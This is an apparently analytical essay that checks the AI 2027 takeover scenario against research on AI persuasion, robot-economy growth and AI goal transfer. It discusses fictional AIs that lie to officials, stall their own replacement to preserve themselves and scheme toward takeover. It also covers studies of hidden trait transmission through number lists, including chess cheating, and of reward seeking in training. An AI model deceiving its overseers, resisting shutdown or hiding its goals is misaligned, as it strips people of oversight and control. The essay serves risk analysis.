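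An official who caught Agent-5 in a lie might therefore become much harder to influence. But Claude had to promote the wrong answer about half the time, often when the quiz taker knew better, whereas Agent-5 would lie rarely and about things that officials can't check. Months of good advice might even increase Agent-5's influence, and none of the experiments gave an AI that long to earn someone's trust.

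An AI seeking power may need to get officials to act more than it needs to change their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the next. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A fact-heavy approach, for example, was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting people to sign.

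The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with a petition, but it got signatures mostly from people who were already sympathetic. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is more like the sympathetic group, since it already wants to beat China and Agent-5 only has to get it to act. The generals are harder to persuade, because Agent-5 first has to convince them that China is building terrifying new weapons. Signing a petition is also a much smaller commitment than giving an AI control of weapons, a decision that a general has to defend to other people.

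Competing advice is the bigger problem for Agent-5, because it could cancel much of the AI's influence. Participants in these studies heard one side, whereas a minister normally hears from departments that want different things and from opponents looking for mistakes. In the story, officials lack this protection because nearly everyone in power consults the same system. Agent-5's ability to persuade them therefore depends on whether officials would rely on one AI so completely.

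### An AI to argue back

Buterin thinks people could resist even a superhuman persuader if they had help. He wants individuals to have an AI that runs on their own device, is explicitly loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. This AI could be useful even if it were slightly less intelligent than the persuader, because the person would no longer face the persuader alone. He mentions a Taiwanese phone app, Message Checker, which scans messages for suspicious links and rumours. He also welcomes the break-up of the internet into smaller communities, because then no single AI could dominate what everyone reads.

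Buterin admits that getting such tools to everyone would be very difficult on *AI 2027*'s schedule. But if the important decisions all happen within one election cycle, it would be enough to protect the people who make them, mainly politicians, civil servants and some company staff. In his experience, many of them are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

The persuasion research supports him in two ways. With the right training, a small model became about as persuasive as a much larger one, so a defender may not need the best AI to argue well. AI can also check facts quickly. In the 2025 study, a model with web search rated the accuracy of claims much as professional fact-checkers did (a correlation of 0.84). An assistant like that could check all 37 claims in a conversation while its owner was still reading the first few.

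Agent-5's most important claims would be harder to check. A web search can't settle whether China is secretly preparing an AI-assisted first strike, or whether Agent-5 is loyal. The assistant would need access to classified material, and the government would have to trust whoever built the assistant. It could still point out when a recommendation gives Agent-5 more power or leaves out opposing arguments. Officials might find these warnings useful if they didn't tire of them.

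The more basic objection is about who builds the assistants, and when. In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, one commenter challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story up to 2035. The commenter predicted that he would have trouble with the dates, because nobody would be able to build a good enough defender until 2028, and by then OpenBrain and Agent-5 might already be undermining anyone who tried.

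How serious this is depends on how far ahead the leading company is. A competitor only a month behind OpenBrain could supply a capable assistant in 2027, but if the nearest competitor is many months behind, its assistant may not understand what Agent-5 is doing. A competitor's AI could also be misaligned, as DeepCent's is, and make a deal with Agent-5. Buterin's proposal would work best if officials adopted it early, while they could still test the assistants without help from the AI they were worried about.

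### Americans who already distrust AI

An AI that wanted public support in the United States would start at a disadvantage. AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The next month, Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* compared five surveys and found this in all of them. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

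The fictional public in *AI 2027* feels much the same. In July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove.

The experiments suggest that opinions like these can change, at least briefly. If everyone in the 64% had one conversation with an AI, and 48% of them changed their minds, as opponents did in the British policy experiments, the share who thought AI was moving too fast would fall to about 33%. This estimate is generous, because many people who distrust AI wouldn't agree to the conversation, and most of the average shift in those experiments disappeared within months.

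People might also resist because the AI has an obvious interest in the answer. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to make it less persuasive, according to earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. Distrust may therefore protect people only if they suspect the AI's motives, and a survey question about whether AI is moving too fast doesn't measure that suspicion.

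In the scenario, the President turns down the talks with China that most of the public wants, and Agent-5 wins people over only later, largely through new medicines and rising incomes. Voters could punish the politicians who trusted it, but the next national election is in November 2028, about eleven months after humans have probably lost control.

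## Could AI-run economic zones grow that fast?

Even if a president follows all of an AI's advice, the robots it needs still have to be built. In *AI 2027*, special economic zones produce them in 2028. Governments waive their usual rules in these zones, and an AI plans production.

At first people do much of the physical work under the AI's direction. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the zones could even hire workers who know nothing about construction, and compared them to a "moist robot". The zones also buy goods from the ordinary economy and strip it of reusable equipment. In *AI 2027* this trade helps enormously early on, but less once the robot economy (factories and robots that build more factories and robots with little human labour) needs more than people can supply.

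Both governments want weapons, but most of the zones' capacity goes to building more capacity. This makes military sense only if growth is very fast. Suppose factories can double their capacity in eight months by building only more factories. A general who waits those eight months and then switches everything to weapons will, after sixteen months, have as many as a general who made weapons from the start, and will be ahead from then on. If doubling took twenty years, as it roughly does for the modern economy, catching up would take forty years. The AI's preference for factories also leaves it running an industrial base that can switch to making almost anything.

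AI 2027 describes a robot economy that is making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. It estimates that this economy would double in size in about a year if it had to supply itself, and sooner if it could trade.

### Bombers, car plants and algae

The first comparison behind these figures is with the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making planes and tanks. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) gives the example of Willow Run. Three years after the US government asked Ford to build the factory, it was producing a bomber every hour. Ford had almost unlimited money, government support, talented managers, and experience of building and staffing factories. Alexander expects a superintelligence to get all of these. In 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American carmakers combined, excluding Tesla, so an AI company could buy the plants.

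Kokotajlo explained to 80,000 Hours why the team guessed that a superintelligence could do such a conversion five times as fast. He argued that the best industrialists are much faster than very good ones, which suggests that people are nowhere near the fastest possible pace. If Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk.

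This is reasonable evidence that better management helps, but it can only remove delays caused by management. Concrete still needs time to set, and someone still has to make the machine tools. Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, admits in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he is sceptical that superintelligence could do in one year what took three years in the 1940s, though he says he has only "vague heuristics" to support his objection.

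The second comparison is with a modern car plant. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons and has a bit over half the factory's floor area. A tall building probably weighs more per square foot than a factory, so *AI 2027* concludes that the plant weighs well under a million tons and produces more than its own weight in vehicles every year.

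But most of that weight arrives at the plant as steel and finished parts. To copy itself, an economy also needs the steelworks, chip factories, mines and power stations that supply the plant, and making a ton of cars isn't the same as making a ton of machine tools. The calculation shows that final assembly can be fast, which is the easiest part of the growth claim to believe.

Living things double much faster. Some plants and insects double in weeks, and algae that doubled twice a day could spread from almost nothing across the whole ocean in two months. The authors use these examples to show what physics allows, but don't expect the first robot factories to double nearly that fast.

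### Forethought's estimate, and a later one

A month after the scenario came out, Forethought published *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note on the same question. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to start after AI has automated research, and to go more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training finishes, but would need years to produce millions of robots.

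"The Industrial Explosion" divides the growth into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and eventually tiny machines build things at a molecular scale. The paper estimates that the first stage could multiply physical output by about ten. Coaching might make workers twice as productive, better-run firms might triple output, and people leaving office jobs might double the number of manual workers. Together these multiply output by twelve, which the paper rounds down to ten. Assuming that twice as many workers would double output seems generous, because adding workers to a production line already at full capacity can't double what it makes.

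One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of the speed of the robot stage uses 2022 figures for American manufacturers, which added about $2.6 trillion of value that year using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output could become new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management would cut this to a year or less.

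The other estimate starts from a single humanoid robot that costs $100,000. It works day and night and is twice as productive as an average labourer, so it does work worth about $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. That calculation assumes there is factory space to rent. If the robots also had to build their factories, doubling their number would take one to two years, though cheap AI office work might reduce that to about one year.

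Both methods point to a doubling time of roughly a year, but the same appendix ends by putting the first doublings at "a few years". That difference matters a lot over the scenario's short period.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used much better data from US government tables, which show what 402 industries buy from one another and what machines and buildings each industry owns. Binder calculated the fastest rate at which this whole system of industries could copy itself if it could also manufacture its own workers. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

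Today's economy grows slowly because a new factory needs people to staff it, so we consume about four fifths of what we make. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, which allows for changes in production methods, gives a central estimate of four to eight months for the shortest doubling time.

The objection to the car-plant comparison doesn't apply to these figures, because they include the steelworks and power stations. The figures also contradict most economists, who, according to *AI Industrial Takeoff, Part 1*, expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder thinks those economists mostly avoid the question by assuming that AI won't be able to do everything people do.

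However, an economy can grow at the maximum rate only once it has the right mix of machines, and much of today's economy is shops and offices. When Binder modelled the change from today's economy, overall production took several years to double. Electricity generation took about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production rose from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. *AI 2027* has production reaching a million robots a month within its zones' first year, so it assumes that a change that takes years in Binder's model happens in months.

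Someone shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum. They thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little indication of how likely it is. That seems about right, since the tables don't include politics, strikes or mistakes.

### Would the zones fill the ocean?

By early 2030 in *AI 2027*, the robot economy has filled the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean. We can check this against the scenario's own growth figure, which is that economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32 times, over a few years. That would shorten a doubling time of 20 years to about 7.6 months.

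From mid-2028 to early 2030 is about 19 months, enough for two and a half doublings. The robot economy would become nearly six times as large (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7).

Suppose the zones' factories, mines and power plants cover 10,000 square kilometres in mid-2028, about the area of Lebanon. That is a generous assumption for zones that governments have only just created. If the area grows in step with output, it reaches about 57,000 square kilometres by early 2030, roughly the area of Croatia. This could easily fill the zones if a sixth of their area was already in use in mid-2028. But even if all the new construction were at sea, it would cover little more than 0.01% of the ocean's roughly 360 million square kilometres.

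To cover a tenth of the ocean in that time, the zones would have to start at over six million square kilometres, about two thirds the area of the United States. If they started at the size of Lebanon instead, they would have to double almost twelve times, once every seven weeks.

The doubling time might shrink as robots get better, which could make such fast growth possible. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how quickly costs fall in other industries as production rises. They concluded that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

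If the doubling time halves after every doubling, the doublings take 7.6 months, then 3.8, then 1.9, and so on. In theory, infinitely many fit into about 15 months, and the robots run out of ocean before the end of 2029. If halving the doubling time takes three doublings, the figure for the economy as a whole, the first speed-up comes only after 23 months, which is too late. Running out of ocean that soon therefore requires an assumption near the most favourable in the range, and growth far more than 32 times as fast as today's. At the other extreme, a steady doubling time of three years would make the robot economy only 44% larger by early 2030.

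Sixfold growth is therefore too little to fill "large parts" of the ocean, unless the phrase means a very modest area. This undercuts the last chapter, where the AI asks to expand into places where people live because it has run out of room. With sixfold growth, it would still have plenty of room in 2030. The mismatch affects the takeover less, because by then the AI already has the weapons and both governments' trust.

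### How many robots the world makes now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had been doubling.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
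| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The world makes about 56,000 humanoids, four-legged robots and robot arms a month, so the scenario's million a month would be about 18 times as many. Including robot vacuum cleaners would raise current output to about four million a month, but the scenario's figure is clearly for machines that can do factory work.

There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, the year's total would be about 64,000, as many as the zones in *AI 2027* make in two days. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, and it is easy to grow quickly from such a small base.

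Tesla's conversion of a car line in Fremont, California, is a small test of how fast a car plant can be converted. According to Shimabukuro (2026), the last Model S and Model X cars left the line in early May, and Tesla planned to start making its Optimus humanoid robots there in late July or August. Musk called this "an insanely fast speed" but wouldn't commit to a production target. A schedule of about four months for one line makes the scenario's conversions seem less far-fetched, though a factory can open quickly and then take years to produce much.

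Denain and Rivière suppose that humanoid robot production reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, just before a huge jump in demand. A million a month would be 60 times that rate. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during World War II. At that pace, a sixtyfold increase would take about four years, until the end of 2031.

If superintelligent managers work five times as fast, they fit five years of wartime growth into one, and output grows about 170-fold (2.8^5). That is far more than the scenario requires by the end of 2028. Working four times as fast would be just about enough, while working twice as fast would bring production to a million a month one year later than in the scenario. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the speedup, which Kokotajlo estimated by considering how much faster Musk is than other industrialists.

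Denain and Rivière make their own forecast of humanoid robot production if demand jumps at the end of 2027, assuming that ordinary people are in charge and robots don't build robots. They think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. So even without superintelligence, the world might get fairly close to a million a month two years after the scenario reaches that rate.

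### Parts, power, mines and permits

Floor space is not the main obstacle. A humanoid factory can probably make nearly as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars. Making a million robots a month would take about 130 million square feet, or roughly 24 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The world makes around 90 million vehicles a year, so converting about a seventh of its car plants would be enough. In the West, converting a plant takes 6 to 10 months and building a new one takes two years or more. A rushed build in China can take 6 to 9 months.

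Parts are a bigger problem. Each joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a set of precise gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Current production of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if they were used for nothing else. The scenario needs 24 times as many. Denain and Rivière think a tenfold to thirtyfold increase is plausible by the end of 2030 if demand jumps, because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. The scenario would need most of that increase within a year, and more if the robots had dexterous hands, since the current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand.

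Chip production might also slow growth. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* had thought that doubling advanced chip production every year could be the main difficulty, but on balance still expected fairly fast growth.

The robots wouldn't use much electricity. At half a kilowatt each, a year's output of 12 million would need 6 gigawatts, as much as OpenBrain's computers use in 2026 in *AI 2027*. Smelters, factories and data centres need much more. One reader of Mowshowitz's blog complained that the scenario never explains who builds the power supply for its computers in time, and another replied that the zones have few of the regulations that normally slow construction. But even without permit delays, turbines and transformers would still have to be manufactured. If generation takes four years to double, as in Binder's model, it grows by only about a third between mid-2028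 and early 2030. The zones could take nearly all of that increase, leaving almost none for everyone else.

Mining seems less likely to stop growth altogether. Binder finds that even large cost increases do little harm, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. Oil is the one resource that would really run short, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. A commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff, Part 1* was more worried about gold and silver, which electronics use. The commenter estimated that getting today's supply from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, though people would use less as prices rose. *AI 2027* predicts that superintelligences will find new deposits and send robots to mine the seabed. That could work eventually, but it's hard to imagine building a whole new mining industry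 in 19 months.

Max Harms of MIRI also expected more bottlenecks than the scenario shows. He wasn't sure that the AI would need zones, since it might persuade people to let it build wherever it liked. He also doubted that it would need so many humanoid robots, because billions of people already have that shape and can follow instructions. A designer starting from scratch might prefer a small body with long arms, or four legs with wheels for feet.

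In the discussion of Harms's review, one of the scenario's authors conceded that the scenario should have emphasized humanoids less, but still thought they would be useful early on, because a company that can mass-produce only a few designs should choose those that can do the most kinds of work. Relying less on humanoids probably makes the growth forecast a little more plausible, because simple arms and vehicles need fewer reducers and manufacturers already know how to make them in large numbers.

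### Real zones are slower

The best-known real special economic zone is Shenzhen, which China opened to foreign investment in 1980. According to official figures, its economy grew by about 20% a year for four decades, doubling in a little under four years each time. Shenzhen could also draw workers and capital from the rest of China and sell to the rest of the world, much as the zones in *AI 2027* do. Those zones' economies double every 7.6 months, six times as fast. However, Shenzhen needed people, who take about twenty years to grow up. If robots can replace them, Shenzhen's record is weaker evidence of how fast a zone could grow.

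Newer zones are mostly for data centres. Wiseman and colleagues argued for "special compute zones" in Britain in 2024, and in January 2025 the British government announced AI Growth Zones, with faster planning decisions and better access to power. As in the scenario, a government is relaxing its rules so as not to fall behind in AI. But data centres don't build more data centres, and ministers and companies still decide what to build in the zones.

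Alexander suggests in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the first economic zone might cover a few blocks of Detroit around existing car plants, with later ones on cheap land such as desert. Starting with existing plants would save construction time, but it would put the AI's first factories among voters, unions and city councils.

Binder thinks local resistance would slow growth without stopping it, because if one American state bans the robots, another will take them and collect the profits. If America refuses them, China may accept them. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage here. They might if clearing land and overruling objections matter more than having the best AI.

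### Kokotajlo and Rudolf on the long run

In Rudolf's *A History of the Future*, robot factories on Mars grow exponentially and are on course to cover the planet by 2055. Kokotajlo calculated in a comment that if America and China sent enough equipment to cover one square mile, about 25 doublings would cover nearly the whole surface. He agreed that a robotic factory could double in about a year, so he considered 25 years reasonable for technology slightly better than today's.

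But Kokotajlo thought that vastly superhuman AIs would invent vastly better industry, and that within a year or two a robot economy would be growing about as fast as grass. Grass doubles every few weeks. With a doubling time of three weeks, the same 25 doublings would take less than a year and a half.

Rudolf replied that AI research doesn't slow down in the story. The AIs keep getting more intelligent, but they have to wait for expensive experiments, and by then a lack of intelligence is no longer what limits the world's progress. Kokotajlo accepted that such bottlenecks exist but thought they would cause much less delay.

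The growth figure in *AI 2027* is closer to Rudolf's view than to Kokotajlo's. Its doubling time of 7.6 months is about two thirds of Rudolf's one year, but roughly ten times as long as the doubling time of grass. The ocean, though, fits Kokotajlo's expectations quite well, which may be why it is in the story. Binder's data show what existing methods can do, so they support Rudolf's figure for the early years. Nobody has comparable data on machines that a superintelligence might invent, so the longer forecast depends on how much better than today's machines the forecaster thinks they could be.

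### Would slower growth prevent a takeover?

Davidson and Hadshar point out that many routes to AI takeover go through new factories and robots, so faster industrial growth would let an AI overthrow humanity sooner. Slower growth should then delay takeover, but in *AI 2027* people have probably lost control by the end of 2027, before the zones exist. Agent-5 is patient, and its influence over officials doesn't depend on how quickly the factories are built.

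During a delay, however, the AI would still depend on people to keep industry running, and they would have more time to catch it in a lie, develop better ways to read its goals, or elect someone who distrusts it. Suppose people have a 20% chance each year of discovering the scheme and stopping it. If production reaches a million robots a month at the end of 2031 instead of 2028, the three extra years cut the AI's chance of success roughly in half (0.8^3 is 0.51). If the yearly chance is only 5%, the AI keeps about 86% of its original chance. How much a delay helps therefore depends on whether people are still looking for the problem, and in the race ending they have mostly stopped.

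Slower growth would also weaken the case for creating the zones. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. If output doubled every 7.6 months, it would produce almost nine times as much, and at Shenzhen's pace only about 1.4 times. A president who expected Shenzhen's pace could keep the permits and inspectors, and spend a year negotiating with China, without falling far behind.

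## Could an AI pass its goals to its successor and make a deal with its rival?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is the main beneficiary of the takeover, and by 2035 the surface of the Earth matches its idea of utopia. This outcome requires Agent-4's goals to survive two replacements, first by Agent-5 and then by Consensus-1, which Agent-5 designs with its Chinese rival. If either replacement goes wrong, humans might still lose control, but to an AI that none of the scheming AIs intended to build.

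### Agent-4 has the same problem as its makers

OpenBrain couldn't give Agent-4 the goals the company wanted, because it had no way to set an AI's goals directly and no reliable way to check them. Agent-4 starts with the same ignorance and the same few improvised methods. It also doesn't know exactly what it wants, because training has left it with a mix of drives, such as writing code that works and gaining knowledge and power, and it can't easily tell which are real goals and which are habits.

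Agent-4 postpones that question by giving Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 can pursue this goal without sharing Agent-4's love of research. It only needs to gather power, remove threats and leave Agent-4 free to work out the rest later. Even this simpler goal could go wrong, because Agent-5 might take "safe" too literally and store Agent-4 on a disk in a vault.

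AI 2027 argues that Agent-4 could work out how to pass its goals to its successor mostly because it has so much labour. Its 300,000 copies work at 60 times human speed, so in a month each does five years of thinking and together they do 1.5 million researcher-years of work. They concentrate on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network produces its answers, which takes a lot of thought and relatively little computing power. They begin with tiny networks, work out which algorithms these have learned, and write simpler programs that do the same job. Then they find out which of their methods still work on larger networks. Eventually Agent-4 understands its own network well enough to rewrite much of it as readable, though very long, code, and the result is Agent-5.

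This would give Agent-4 a big advantage over OpenBrain, which has to infer a model's goals from its behaviour and a few rough probes. But nobody knows whether a network that size can be turned into readable code. In the scenario, Agent-3's copies fail at the same task. They more or less try to make Agent-4 follow the company's rules, but they fail for much the same reasons as the human staff. Agent-4 starts out as a copy of Agent-3, but further training changes its goals.

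### Might Agent-4 stall instead?

Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, argues that Agent-4 would hesitate to make itself obsolete. Gatlen's intuitive estimates are a 7.4% chance that Agent-4 could align Agent-5 well enough within a month and a 21.3% chance that it would believe it had done so. On these figures, if Agent-4 recognised every real success, it would be wrong about two thirds of the times it thought it had succeeded (1 − 7.4/21.3).

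An uncertain Agent-4 might do mediocre work on its replacement and put its real effort into finding the replacement's faults. Gatlen gives a 58.2% chance of a delay of at least three months if Agent-4 isn't satisfied with the alignment. Given a 78.7% chance that it won't be satisfied after a month, the overall chance is about 46%.

*AI 2027* partly agrees. In its scenario, Agent-4 holds back research that would lead to its replacement by an AI it doesn't control. But it predicts that Agent-4 would solve the alignment problem quickly enough that the delay would hardly matter. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because that happens constantly in their ordinary work. The collective wants to preserve itself and expand its influence, and a loyal successor would help with both.

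Agent-4 couldn't stall for long anyway. DeepCent is only two months behind, so after three months OpenBrain would probably have lost its lead and would be looking for someone to blame. Gatlen also expects outside pressure to eventually force Agent-4 to go ahead.

During the delay, however, Agent-4 and OpenBrain's safety team would both want a reliable way to read Agent-5's goals, and both would want to know about its faults. They would disagree about what to do with the results, since Agent-4 wants a successor loyal to itself. If the safety team got a working tool first, it could also use it on Agent-4.

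### Is Agent-4 too passive?

One critic found it strange that Agent-4, despite being so capable, does little besides work on the next model. It could also escape, make money, bribe or persuade important people, arrange a change of leadership at OpenBrain, or offer itself to another company on better terms. The critic took this focus on the next model as a sign that the authors think about danger only in terms of training runs.

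A reader replied that Agent-4 isn't idle, because it takes over by building a loyal Agent-5. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said on AXRP that an AI in this position does better by staying and earning trust than by risking discovery.

A footnote to *AI 2027* lists reasons they might be wrong. One is the difficulty of aligning a successor, which Lifland also mentioned. Another is that OpenBrain might react weakly to an escape, because it is in a race and could only apply hasty fixes to the copies it still had. An escaped copy could also act quickly and aggressively without asking humans for approval.

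AI 2027 explains why Agent-4 doesn't attempt a dramatic escape better than it explains why Agent-4 doesn't try something quieter. Agent-4 could try to influence managers without leaving the data centre, as Agent-5 does a month later. Waiting also turns out to be quite dangerous. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence against Agent-4, the Oversight Committee comes within two votes of suspending it, and in the slowdown ending OpenBrain shuts it down. Waiting is safer only if Agent-4 expects to stay undetected. AI 2027 does describe that as very plausible, so perhaps Agent-4 made a reasonable bet and was unlucky. But the critic could fairly ask why it did nothing to influence the vote.

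### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Researchers already know of one way in which a model can pass on a trait without anyone intending it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
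2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes says "cat" far more often than before. No person reading the lists would see anything about cats in them.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that more complicated traits can pass between models too. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number lists, which contained no names or French, answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. Another teacher always tried to cheat at a chess task that it couldn't win honestly. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared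 with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers without this tendency cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

Dubiński and colleagues did their study partly because a secret loyalty has the same basic structure as a rule that applies only under certain conditions. But they didn't test loyalty itself, and the student was always weaker than its teacher. In the chess task and a letter-counting task, students gained roughly half of what set the teacher apart from the original model. If each generation passed on half of what it had received, the fifth would have only about 3% of the original trait, so Agent-4 would need a more dependable way to pass on its goals.

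The effect also seems to need closely related models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a preference for owls passed between models built from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests between Qwen and OLMo in both directions. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4% before training. An OLMo student with a Qwen teacher that preferred cats named cats 1.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, which is no real change.

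Even between related models, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a network and leaves the rest unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it was given the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. The original model mentioned wolves in 9%. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA for their students, so their stronger results don't show whether the effect occurs without it.

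It also isn't clear what the student inherits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher with a favourite colour often made its student favour related colours as well. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that tests with a teacher that loves owls can't show whether the student loves owls too or only thinks about them more. This difference would matter a lot for Agent-4, because a successor could think about Agent-4 constantly and still oppose it.

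Agent-5 may well use a completely new design, so hidden signals in training data would probably be a poor way to control it. Such signals fit an earlier part of *AI 2027* much better, where OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day using data that the previous day's version generated. Consecutive versions are nearly identical, so a flaw could pass from one to the next even if people checked the data. These experiments therefore give some support to the idea that a model could accidentally pass flaws to its own later versions, but little to the idea that Agent-4 could deliberately pass its goals to a successor with a different design.

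### Training can change an inherited goal

A successor also goes through its own training, which can strengthen or weaken whatever it inherited. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework describing which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a toy model, that enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even when it starts out very rare.

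Training can spread a trait without rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this on small models with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's growth to its correlation with success. Suppose 10% of a model's answers show some trait, and these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the rest average 0.5. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the trait's share rises to 11.8% after one round and about 41% after ten. But a trait that never appears in the model's answers can't become more or less common this way.

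This mechanism could help Agent-4 or hurt it. It would not remove Agent-5's loyalty to Agent-4 if that loyalty never affected Agent-5's answers during training. But if the loyalty lowered Agent-5's scores, it would tend to fade, and a general desire for reward might replace it.

There is some evidence that a model's goals shift during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. If that also happened to Agent-5, Agent-4 would lose influence over it for the same reason as OpenBrain. Agent-4 has much more control over how Agent-5 is built than a human team would, so it could try to correct for this if it saw the problem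 coming.

Goals could also spread among copies of the same model. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one copy with an ambitious long-term goal might pass it to others through shared memory or a shared context, so the goal might need to arise only once. For this reason, OpenBrain's decision to lock Agent-4's shared memory in the slowdown ending would seem sensible even if the copies had not already made plans together.

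People can use training to spread good traits as well. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on beneficial traits into a model's ordinary training. The model became more truthful, more transparent, more open to correction and harder to steer towards harm. It also improved on dozens of tests in areas the extra data didn't cover. So Agent-4 may be able to train its goals into its successor, but in that case OpenBrain may be able to train in good traits first.

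### AI agents already do some alignment research

The closest real work to Agent-4's project is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault at the same time. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and posted their results to a shared forum. A run could last up to 48 hours.

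The best methods reduced all ten faults and mostly preserved the models' general abilities. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues had collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

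Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't quite fair. The humans had up to eight hours for an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it did, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour and the humans $150, so a company could afford to run many agents.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 did part of the alignment training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, the resulting model came close to the released version's scores on the ten faults, so the training worked well by the available measures.

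Unlike Agent-4, the agents in this study had a way to measure success. People had already defined deception and sycophancy and built tests for them, so the agents could try something, see a score and try again. Agent-4 needs Agent-5 to stay loyal after Agent-5 becomes powerful enough to do as it likes, which Agent-4 can't test in advance. The study's rules also stopped the agents from training a model to imitate their own behaviour. The results therefore show that AI can shape another model's behaviour towards a measurable target, but they provide little evidence about whether it could pass on its own goals.

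### Turning a deal into a new AI

In the second replacement, Agent-5 has to deal with an AI it didn't build. DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, but it understands what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two AIs want somewhat different things, but neither wants a war, and both would do better if humans stopped interfering.

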